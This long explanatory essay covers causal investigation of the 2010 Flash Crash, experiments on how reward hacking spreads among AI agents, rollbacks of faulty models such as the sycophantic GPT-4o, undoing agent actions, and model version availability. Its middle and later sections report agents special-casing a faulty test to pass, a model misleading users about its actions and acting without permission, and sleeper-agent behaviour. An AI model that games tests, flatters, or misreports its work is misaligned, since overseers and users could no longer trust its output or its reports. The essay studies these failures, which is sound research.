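| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owns |
| 2:40 | Prices of futures and shares begin to fall very fast |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini is 5.1 percent below its 2:32 price. Waiting buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading |
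| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | The main share indices reach their lowest points |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble trades at $39.37, 36 percent below its price at 2:40 |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it started |

The fall reached shares partly through arbitrage, in which traders buy something where it is cheap and sell a close equivalent where it is more expensive. As the E-mini fell, arbitrageurs bought it and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Many small investors also had stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale when the price falls to a set level. There were hardly any buyers for some of these sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices, some at a penny a share.

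### Complete for futures, patchy for shares

For each E-mini trade, the exchange's record gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second and the trade's place in the sequence within that second. It also showed which side had accepted the other's waiting offer. Kirilenko's team used this record for 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. But it contained only completed trades, so the team couldn't see cancelled orders. The CFTC also had the order book, and by early July it could show second by second how the waiting buy orders had disappeared.

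Share trading was harder to reconstruct because the same share trades on many exchanges and private venues at once. Each exchange had different audit trail requirements, and two brokers might record the same customer under different names. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule that required a better system, the agency's staff tried to combine the existing records but couldn't reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They eventually used order books from four exchanges, which contained more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months and captured an estimated 90 percent of the day's activity.

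### A program that sold faster when trading was heavy

The final report attributed the crash mainly to the selling program, which was designed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This approach makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 9% of that, or 900. High-frequency traders buy them but don't want to keep them, so they sell them to one another. If this trading doubles the volume to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next minute, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep any. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary written the day after the final report appeared, attributes the crash to this loop. According to the final report, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts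 in the 14 seconds before the pause but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The strength of the loop depends on how often contracts change hands. Let B be the volume per minute that would exist without the program. Suppose that each contract the program sells adds k contracts of volume before somebody keeps it. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

V′ = B + 0.09kV

As long as k is below about 11, volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). That is 10 percent above B if k is 1, about double B if k is 5.6 and ten times B if k is 10. If k is higher than about 11, volume keeps growing until something stops it. The same rule could therefore be harmless on a quiet day but dangerous when traders are nervous. Volume per minute was nearly eight times higher during the crash than earlier in the day, but many other people were selling too, so the increase can't all be attributed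 to the loop.

The program's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this account. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, while prices fell, and the remaining 40,000 or so in under six minutes after the pause, while prices rose. So it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Heavy selling evidently wasn't enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

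The final report also mentions that the same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts and took price into account. The comparison suggests that speed mattered, but the two days also differed in other ways.

### Sixteen accounts and a third of the trading

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. To find out what these traders did, Kirilenko and colleagues first had to identify them, since nobody in the E-mini market has to register as an intermediary. They looked for accounts that bought and sold steadily but kept only small positions relative to their trading volume. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the others, roughly 190 on a typical day, as market makers. They classified the accounts by their behaviour on 3 to 5 May, so that the crash on 6 May could not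 affect the grouping.

On those three days, the high-frequency traders accounted for 34 percent of E-mini volume, but as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have held anywhere near 75,000 contracts until buyers arrived. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and other traders had to buy the difference.

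The high-frequency traders bought as prices began to fall. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further. Their buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to the price during the crash as on the three days before, but for the market makers this relationship changed.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their conclusions over three versions of a paper based on trades from the same four days. In 2011 they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. In 2014 they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version of 2017 describes how holdings and prices moved together "without making causal inferences", because each affects the other.

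The 2014 version also mentions that the team wanted to measure how much high-frequency trading costs the market makers, but couldn't because the CFTC had ended academic access to the data. The paper and the agencies' final report broadly agree, but they are not independent sources, since the report drew on the paper's first draft.

### One-sided trading and cancelled orders

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for warning signs in the hours before the crash. An intermediary who keeps buying from better-informed traders will lose money and may stop trading. Lopsided trading may be a sign that this is happening. To calculate their measure of it, VPIN, they divided the day into blocks of equal volume, estimated the shares started by buyers and sellers in each block, and averaged the imbalances. If sellers started 24,000 of the 40,000 trades in a block and buyers 16,000,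 the imbalance is 8,000 out of 40,000, or 0.2. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the result by saying that VPIN reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later recalculated VPIN, also from trading data but with a different way of classifying trades, and found that it peaked after the crash and mostly followed trading volume.

In April 2015, five years after the crash, American authorities named a new suspect. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he means to cancel, so that other traders think there is more selling to come. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's program kept up sell orders worth roughly $200 million, at times more than a fifth of all the sell orders in the book, and moved them thousands of times so that they wouldn't trade. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and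 fraud in 2016. Even a full record of completed trades would show almost nothing of such a scheme, because the orders were meant to be cancelled before they traded.

The authorities alleged only that Sarao had contributed to the crash. In 2016, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin tested that claim in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* by reconstructing the whole E-mini order book to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, partly because he had switched off his program before the steepest fall. They found that the data fitted the agencies' original explanation, a large and clumsy sale in a nervous market, but they attached strong warnings to all their causal claims. Sarao's guilty plea established what he had done, but not how much it contributed to the crash.

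### What people meant by "cause"

Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the event. A trigger starts the event at a particular moment, an amplifier makes it bigger once it has begun, and a standing weakness is there beforehand and might have done no harm without the trigger. If a driver brakes suddenly on an icy motorway and thirty cars collide, the braking is the trigger, the short distance between cars is the amplifier and the ice is the weakness.

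| Part | Candidates in the Flash Crash | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The 75,000-contract program | It began at 2:32 and produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year |
| Amplifier | The volume loop, high-frequency traders' sales, arbitrage, stop-loss orders | Volume surged while the intermediaries' holdings stayed small, and falls in shares followed the fall in futures |
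| Standing weakness | A thin order book, a selling rule that ignored price, perhaps Sarao's orders | Waiting buy orders had been dwindling for most of the day |

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". That is fair, but it leaves open which factors were necessary for the crash.

The records did settle several disputes about facts. The market analysis firm Nanex argued that the big seller had only posted offers and waited for others to accept them, which would make the seller hard to blame for pushing the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the seller's orders and found that half were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. The records also show that buy orders became scarce in the E-mini before they did in SPY and the S&P 500 shares. Investigators found no evidence for a popular early theory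 that somebody had typed a wrong number.

No record of 6 May can show whether prices would have crashed without the program, or without Sarao, because both were in the market that day. That is a question of fact, but some of the argument was about what counts as a cause. Kirilenko and colleagues and a critic of high-frequency trading could agree on every trade those 16 accounts made and still disagree about whether someone who behaves as usual, and thereby makes a fall worse, has helped to cause it. People also want explanations for different purposes. A prosecutor wants to know who broke a rule, while an exchange wants to know what it could change to prevent another crash, and for that purpose market conditions may matter more than what any one trader did.

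Within weeks of the crash, regulators began a trial of automatic pauses for individual shares, before their staff could say what had caused it. Pauses were an obvious thing to try because the fall in the E-mini had ended at a five-second pause, though one case can't show that the pause made prices recover. The regulators could correct something before they had diagnosed it, as a developer can by restoring an old model.

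### Running a different market

Nobody could rerun 6 May 2010 without the selling program. Restoring the order book would have been easier than erasing the traders' memories of the day or returning the money that had changed hands. Researchers therefore built and ran artificial markets instead.

*A High-Frequency Model for Analyzing the 2010 Flash Crash* describes a simulated market whose traders include market makers, fundamental traders (who trade on what they think shares are worth) and an institution that copies the real selling program. Its designers ran the market many times, changing one condition at a time. They report how the depth of the crash varies with the program's share of trading volume, the number of contracts market makers will hold and how often fundamental traders trade.

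These simulations provide the counterfactual reruns that the historical record lacks. They can show that a selling program of this kind is enough to cause a crash in a market like the simulated one. Whether that market resembles the real one depends on the rules the designers wrote for their traders. Researchers can check some of those rules against records. For example, Kirilenko's figures show a real counterpart to the simulated limit on what intermediaries will hold. Records are less useful for working out what a frightened fund manager would have done at 2:44 if the price had been 2 percent higher. A simulation with different traders could also produce the same price chart for another reason, just as selection among undirected changes reproduced the Darwin Gödel Machine's rising scores.

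### The Consolidated Audit Trail

As a long-term response, the SEC sought better records. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, it proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail that would follow every order for a share or listed option from when it was placed until it traded or lapsed. Each customer would have one identity across all brokers, and exchanges and brokers would synchronise their clocks. The SEC first proposed real-time reporting, but the rule it adopted in 2012 requires reports by eight o'clock the next morning, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a crash.

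The Consolidated Audit Trail took most of the decade to build. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* lists status statements from 2017, 2018 and 2019, and a phased schedule for brokers' reports from 2020. The system now works, but its future isn't secure. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to send the system the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors, which critics had thought would be valuable to hackers, and a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the system's costs. WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* predicts "death by a thousand cuts" and describes pressure from politicians and exchanges.

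The SEC argued that a consolidated audit trail would have dramatically shortened the months of uncertainty in 2010, and for shares that is very likely true. But the longest disputes were about the E-mini futures contract, which already had a complete record of trades and an order book. The Consolidated Audit Trail also excludes futures, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to match two regulators' records to follow it from one market to the other.

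### Testing how cheating spreads

Groups of AI agents can also produce results that nobody planned, but a researcher who owns the group can run experiments on it, which was impossible with the market. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, writing down the design, sample size and predictions before each one began.

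Every agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing special code to pass them, and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. One way to cheat was to write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

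Seven percent of the agents who worked alone cheated, compared with 33 percent of those in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that were not given it and whose shared record was still empty. Someone reading the logs would probably have blamed teamwork for the higher rate.

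From the second round on, agents could see their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The two groups might have differed in other ways, so Vaid also planted records and altered one thing at a time.

| What Vaid changed | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added one accepted cheat to the record | gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
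| Added one accepted cheat to the record | gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| Added a note admitting that the test was faulty | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Added an honest agent's warning to the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | gpt-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% |

The faulty test corresponds to a standing weakness in the crash, the first cheat to a trigger and the shared record to an amplifier. Unlike the crash investigators, Vaid could remove each of them and count what happened. Warnings, for example, worked well before anyone had labelled the cheat, but once the system had accepted it, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the same warning. A record of one team could not have shown how much the order of events mattered.

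Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while other agents cheated 2 percent of the time. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spread depended heavily on the task.

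When two agents on a team cheat, one is not necessarily copying the other. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

Even with this much control, the experiments only partly explain why agents copied the cheat. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. A cheat may also show agents a method that works, which would explain why most of them copied one labelled as rejected. The agents often cited the acceptance when explaining their choices, but Vaid thinks the label experiments are better evidence because written reasoning can leave out what drove a choice.

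### From a test network to an open ecosystem

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not reflect a dependable difference between companies' models, because Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's.

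These conditions do occur together without anyone arranging them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones that other agents then found. It is harder to establish how strongly such behaviour spreads outside controlled experiments. In one real incident, agents passed tricks to one another through a message board, but they probably would not have found it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The board may have changed their behaviour, or it may mostly have attracted agents that were going to cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding who saw what.

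A company could do the same with its own agents, for instance by hiding each newly accepted piece of work from a random half of them for a day. Only a regulator would have the authority to do this across companies. The SEC has done it in financial markets. From 2016 to 2018, it had the shares of some 1,200 small companies trade in larger price steps and compared them with similar shares that kept the old rules.

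Such trials work best when neither group affects the other. A crash hits the whole market at once, so shares still traded under the old rules would fall with the rest. AI agents use code and text from across the internet, so an agent in the comparison group could pick up a cheat that an agent in the other group had left in a public repository the day before.

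## What does a rollback undo, and what does it leave in place?

An AI developer that has kept its files can return an old model to service within a day or so. The rollback restores whatever the developer saved, such as the weights, the standing instructions and the surrounding code, and users get their answers from the old version from then on.

A rollback does not undo the effects the newer version has already had. Suppose an assistant gives bad tax advice for a week before its maker restores the previous version. Some customers have already filed returns based on the advice. Others have posted it on forums, where another developer may collect it as training data. Some have stopped asking their accountants, and one accounting firm has rewritten its software to fit the new version's layout of figures. The rollback prevents further bad advice, but somebody has to find and repair each of these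 effects separately, and the firm's software may break when the old layout returns. A fault can also reach the developer's next model before anyone removes it, as OpenAI's goblins did.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It gave the number of people using ChatGPT each week as about 500 million.

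A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a more complex cause. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

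A signal with a small weight can override the main one if the gap between its scores is much larger. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If they count for 25 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.725, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher and has three times the weight.

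Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users who had liked the update than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

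The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Some users had the flattering version for about five days. OpenAI acted before it fully understood what had gone wrong, and it was still investigating on 2 May. Neither account mentions any attempt to contact people who had acted on the model's encouragement.

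Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel a model release planned for October fits that promise. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Because OpenAI cancelled before the release, customers had nothing to reverse. OpenAI also gave up an improvement, since the model was reportedly less lazy.

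### Why staged release makes reversal cheaper

Developers can keep some of that advantage after launch by releasing a version to a small share of users, waiting, and widening the release if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and an update causes harm in one of every thousand. If everyone gets the update and the developer takes two days to notice, 20,000 conversations go badly. If only 1 percent of users get it, the number is 200, which may still be enough for someone to spot the problem. The old version is still running for everyone else, so the developer only has to switch that 1 percent back, and hardly any customers have adapted to the new version.

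Staged release works only if each stage lasts long enough and somebody measures the right thing. GPT-4o's A/B test was in effect a small first stage, and its result was misleading because users liked a model that agreed with them. OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If people take two months to become dependent on an assistant, a two-day stage won't detect it.

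Several changes made at once can also obscure one another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in its coding products in spring 2026.

| What Anthropic changed | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make answers faster | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
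| Added an instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The faults were not in the model's weights, so restoring an older model would not have fixed any of them. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline that was hard to tell from the usual complaints. Anthropic found the third fault by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. It has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, and "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before going further.

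### How Knight Capital's reversal made matters worse

A partial rollback can be worse than none. Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In summer 2012 it prepared its software for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on 1 August. Eight servers divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market.

The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and never retested the function. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened next.

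1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked.
2. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
3. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because nothing told it that the customers' orders were complete.
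4. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The flag then started Power Peg on those as well.
5. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

After Knight stopped the software, it still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and it had to buy back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. Knight lost over $460 million.

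The removal failed because Knight restored only one part of the system. The servers went back to the old code, in which the flag meant "use Power Peg", but incoming orders still carried the flag with its new meaning. The old code also differed from the version that had worked in 2003, because Knight had since moved the counter. Installing the software in stages gave little protection, probably because the orders that used the flag didn't arrive until the last server was supposed to be ready.

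The parts of an AI product also have to match. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers the earlier configuration, the format of the agent's memory, tool versions, feature flags and the rules for routing requests between models. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short shows what can go wrong when only the model is rolled back. Anthropic introduced the instruction alongside Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but it also lowered the score of the older Opus 4.6. A developer who went back to Opus 4.6 and left the instruction in the prompt would have got worse performance than before.

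### Many copies, lasting memories and downloaded weights

Knight's software made roughly 1,500 trades a second. AI agents are slower, but a developer can run many copies of one version, all with the same fault. If ten thousand agents each take one action a minute, they will take 14.4 million actions during a rollback as long as OpenAI's. It therefore makes sense to stop the agents before restoring the old version. OpenAI's change to the prompt on Sunday night was a milder measure of this kind that limited the harm before the rollback.

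Agents that keep memories are harder to restore. If a faulty version has written "the customer has approved all refunds" in its notes, the restored version will read the note and may act on it. The developer can also restore the notes from last Tuesday, but then the agent loses a change of address that a customer made on Wednesday. It may also pay an invoice a second time because it no longer has a record of the first payment. Any accounts the agent opened remain open until somebody closes them. Restoring the model would not have removed the accounts and messages that agents left behind in AISI's hacking exercise.

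A developer can't roll back a model's weights once it has published them. It can delete the files from its own site, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but every downloaded copy still works without the developer's servers. People may also have fine-tuned the faulty version or trained other models on its outputs. Correcting the original doesn't change those later models, and the developer may not be able to find their owners because so many models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent. Outside groups can still repair their own copies.

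A staged release limits how many people a fault in a hosted model reaches. It can't do this for downloadable weights, because the first person to get them can quickly share them with everyone else. Developers who plan to publish weights could first run the model on their own servers and look for faults while they can still withdraw it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo the actions the model has already taken. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes separate "rollback infrastructure" for that, consisting of tools that void or reverse an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. Some of it already exists. Banks can void fraudulent payments and social media companies can take posts down, but how much anyone can undo depends on the action.

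| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged files in an isolated workspace | Restore a snapshot | Usually nothing, apart from lost work |
| Paid the wrong supplier | Ask the bank to reverse the payment | Delay, fees and perhaps a dispute |
| Posted a false accusation | Ask the platform to remove it | Copies, and readers who believed it |
| Sent out confidential records | Change any passwords they contained | The recipient still has the rest |
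| Injured someone while operating a robot | Pay compensation | The injury |

Chan and colleagues say that standard procedures for undoing actions could address harms such as leaked information. This looks optimistic, because a recipient who deletes a leaked file still knows what they read in it. Chan and colleagues accept that nobody can undo physical harm, and suggest preventing actions that cause it or compensating the victims. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* concludes that developers should identify irreversible actions before switching on a new version, and control those actions more strictly.

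Returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo actions that have already taken effect outside its own workspace, so engineers use compensating actions for those. If an agent has ordered 400 chairs, for example, the system must also send a cancellation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes both steps in its definition of rollback. It describes rollback as the most demanding of its six interventions, because every tool that can change something must offer a way to reverse the change.

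*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, or 6 percent, and that count combines three different operations. Two widely used tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was right but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. Tracing is itself difficult. If an agent learns in June that a supplier's bank details in its memory were forged in March, somebody has to work out which payments relied on them. Most of the systems in the survey keep no record that would help narrow down those payments.

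Rollback is much easier when the agent works in a closed environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working text and its surroundings to the same earlier moment, then gives the agent a summary of what it learned from the failed attempt. With this summary, the agent can avoid a mistake that it could repeat after a plain restoration. Other tools rewind a web browser's navigation or a computer's files and running programs. Neither these tools nor *AgentRewind* can recall an e-mail that the agent has already sent.

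Somebody also has to bear the cost of a reversal. Online shops may resist because they can't predict demand if agents' orders keep being cancelled. People or AI systems also have to check each request. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits are large enough, as American law does by letting customers dispute fraudulent card payments. They also warn of moral hazard, since users might stop supervising their agents if they could reverse any action for free. Insurance could reduce this problem by making users pay a premium or part of each loss.

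### Is the earlier version safe to return to?

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April update, so the version it restored was probably sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI claimed only that this version's answers were "more balanced". In a large service, a lower rate of a fault can still mean a great deal of harm. If a rollback cuts a fault from 5 percent of conversations to 0.5 percent, a service with 10 million conversations a day will still have 50,000 with the fault, and complaints may fall enough that people stop looking for it.

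The tendency may also return if development resumes from the old version with the same rewards, as citrate-eating bacteria did after Lenski's laboratory restored their population from a frozen sample. The developer would then have to change the rewards, or roll back further and lose more of the later improvements.

Older versions can be worse in other ways. On AISI's simulated tasks, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1 did. If Mythos 5.1 had developed an annoying habit, rolling back to Mythos 5 would have been a poor remedy. Before a rollback, a developer needs to test the old version for the problems known now, including any that nobody was looking for when it was released.

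### Training a model back

Developers can also train the faulty version further instead of rolling it back. This keeps its improvements but produces a new version that nobody has used, whereas a rollback restores one with a track record. The two approaches work well together. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o first and then worked on better training, with less pressure to hurry.

Further training helps only if a model hasn't passed the point where training can correct it. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) looked for such a point in emergent misalignment, using a model fine-tuned to hack code. Kolář took checkpoints that had already become misaligned and trained them further, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein looked for an earlier checkpoint to go back to.

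The method asks the model whether its own answers are ethical. When it judges one to be bad, it writes a better one, and training uses the pair. The full loss is the ordinary loss for the task plus 0.1 times a preference loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives the same answer, β sets how strongly differences between the two count, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When training starts, the model and its copy agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

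Every misaligned checkpoint became aligned again on Kolář's test. Training on good answers alone did not work, so the correction depended on examples of bad ones. Developers therefore have another reason to keep records of failures after withdrawing the version that produced them.

The evidence covers one training scenario and one Qwen model with only 4 billion weights, which Kolář fine-tuned with LoRA. A larger Qwen model scored the answers to 24 questions, each asked 100 times, on a scale out of 100. It sometimes gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers it disagreed with. In a comparison of several methods, models without corrective training averaged 85 and those trained with Kolář's method averaged 91, so by this measure there was not much misalignment to correct. Kolář also concludes that the models could still tell right from wrong. A model that had lost this ability might approve its own bad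 answers, and the training would then have no basis for correcting them.

The method also failed on a sleeper agent while the planted behaviour stayed dormant. The model's answers to ordinary questions were fine, so its review found nothing to correct. Once Kolář activated the behaviour, the review flagged it as wrong and training corrected it. Restoring a checkpoint saved before the behaviour was planted would remove it even if nobody knew the trigger, but the developer would first need a reason to go back.

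## How long do old model versions stay available?

Rollback is possible only if the old version still exists in a usable form. A company may announce that it has retired a model but keep the weights in storage. A model may also remain available after the product in which it misbehaved has been discontinued.

### Four kinds of availability

| What survives | Who can use it | What they can study |
|---|---|---|
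| Weights in storage | Nobody, until someone loads them | How the weights differ from another version's |
| A version the developer can run | The developer's staff and invited guests | New tests, activations, steering, further training |
| A version outsiders can query | Anyone with an account | Repeats of published tests and comparisons with newer models, but not the internals |
| The complete product, with its prompts, filters and tools | Whoever can run all the parts together | What users experienced, and why an incident happened |

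A developer that can run an old version can do most of the diagnostic work described so far, including tests that nobody had thought of when that version was new. But some faults have causes outside the weights. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short made its coding product worse without changing the model, so an archive of weights alone would not include the cause.

The tools and settings used to run a model expire on their own schedules. OpenAI planned to shut down its stored prompts and its testing service on 30 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its API (the interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model) rejects the temperature setting. A researcher repeating an old test at temperature zero therefore has to use an earlier version of the API, but that doesn't work for the newest models.

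### Fixed names and moving names

Software requests a model by name. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is meant to refer to one version for as long as it exists, and using such a name is called version pinning. Companies reassign other names to newer models. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash that May. OpenAI's chat-latest refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends other names for finished products. Names that change in this way suit people who want improvements without changing their code, but they are a poor choice for research because the name alone doesn't identify the version that gave an answer.

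Even a model name that looks fixed can later point to a different model. On 6 May 2025 Google pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a dated preview, to a newer version. It has since done the same with finished models. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It gave that notice for two of them on 2 November, and since 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

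Redirecting requests to another model can keep a shop's chatbot running, although Google warned that some requests would need changes. Anthropic's API instead returns an error when someone asks for a retired model. That would stop the chatbot, but it is much safer for research. Suppose a researcher has been measuring every week how often Gemini 2.5 Pro tampers with software tests. If the rate jumped in the first week of December, the researcher might look for a change in the model's behaviour, unaware that requests had been redirected to a different model.

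### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the versions of GPT-4 dated March and June 2023 whether numbers were prime. In the first release of their results, the March version got 97.6 percent right and the June version 2.4 percent, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated and took the result as proof.

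The study's 500 test numbers were all prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test, with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was checking, so the apparent collapse in accuracy was a change from one habitual guess to another. The critique also objects that the study tested whether GPT-4's code would run exactly as written, and marked the June version down for adding text around it. It argues that fine-tuning can easily change a model's behavior without removing its capabilities.

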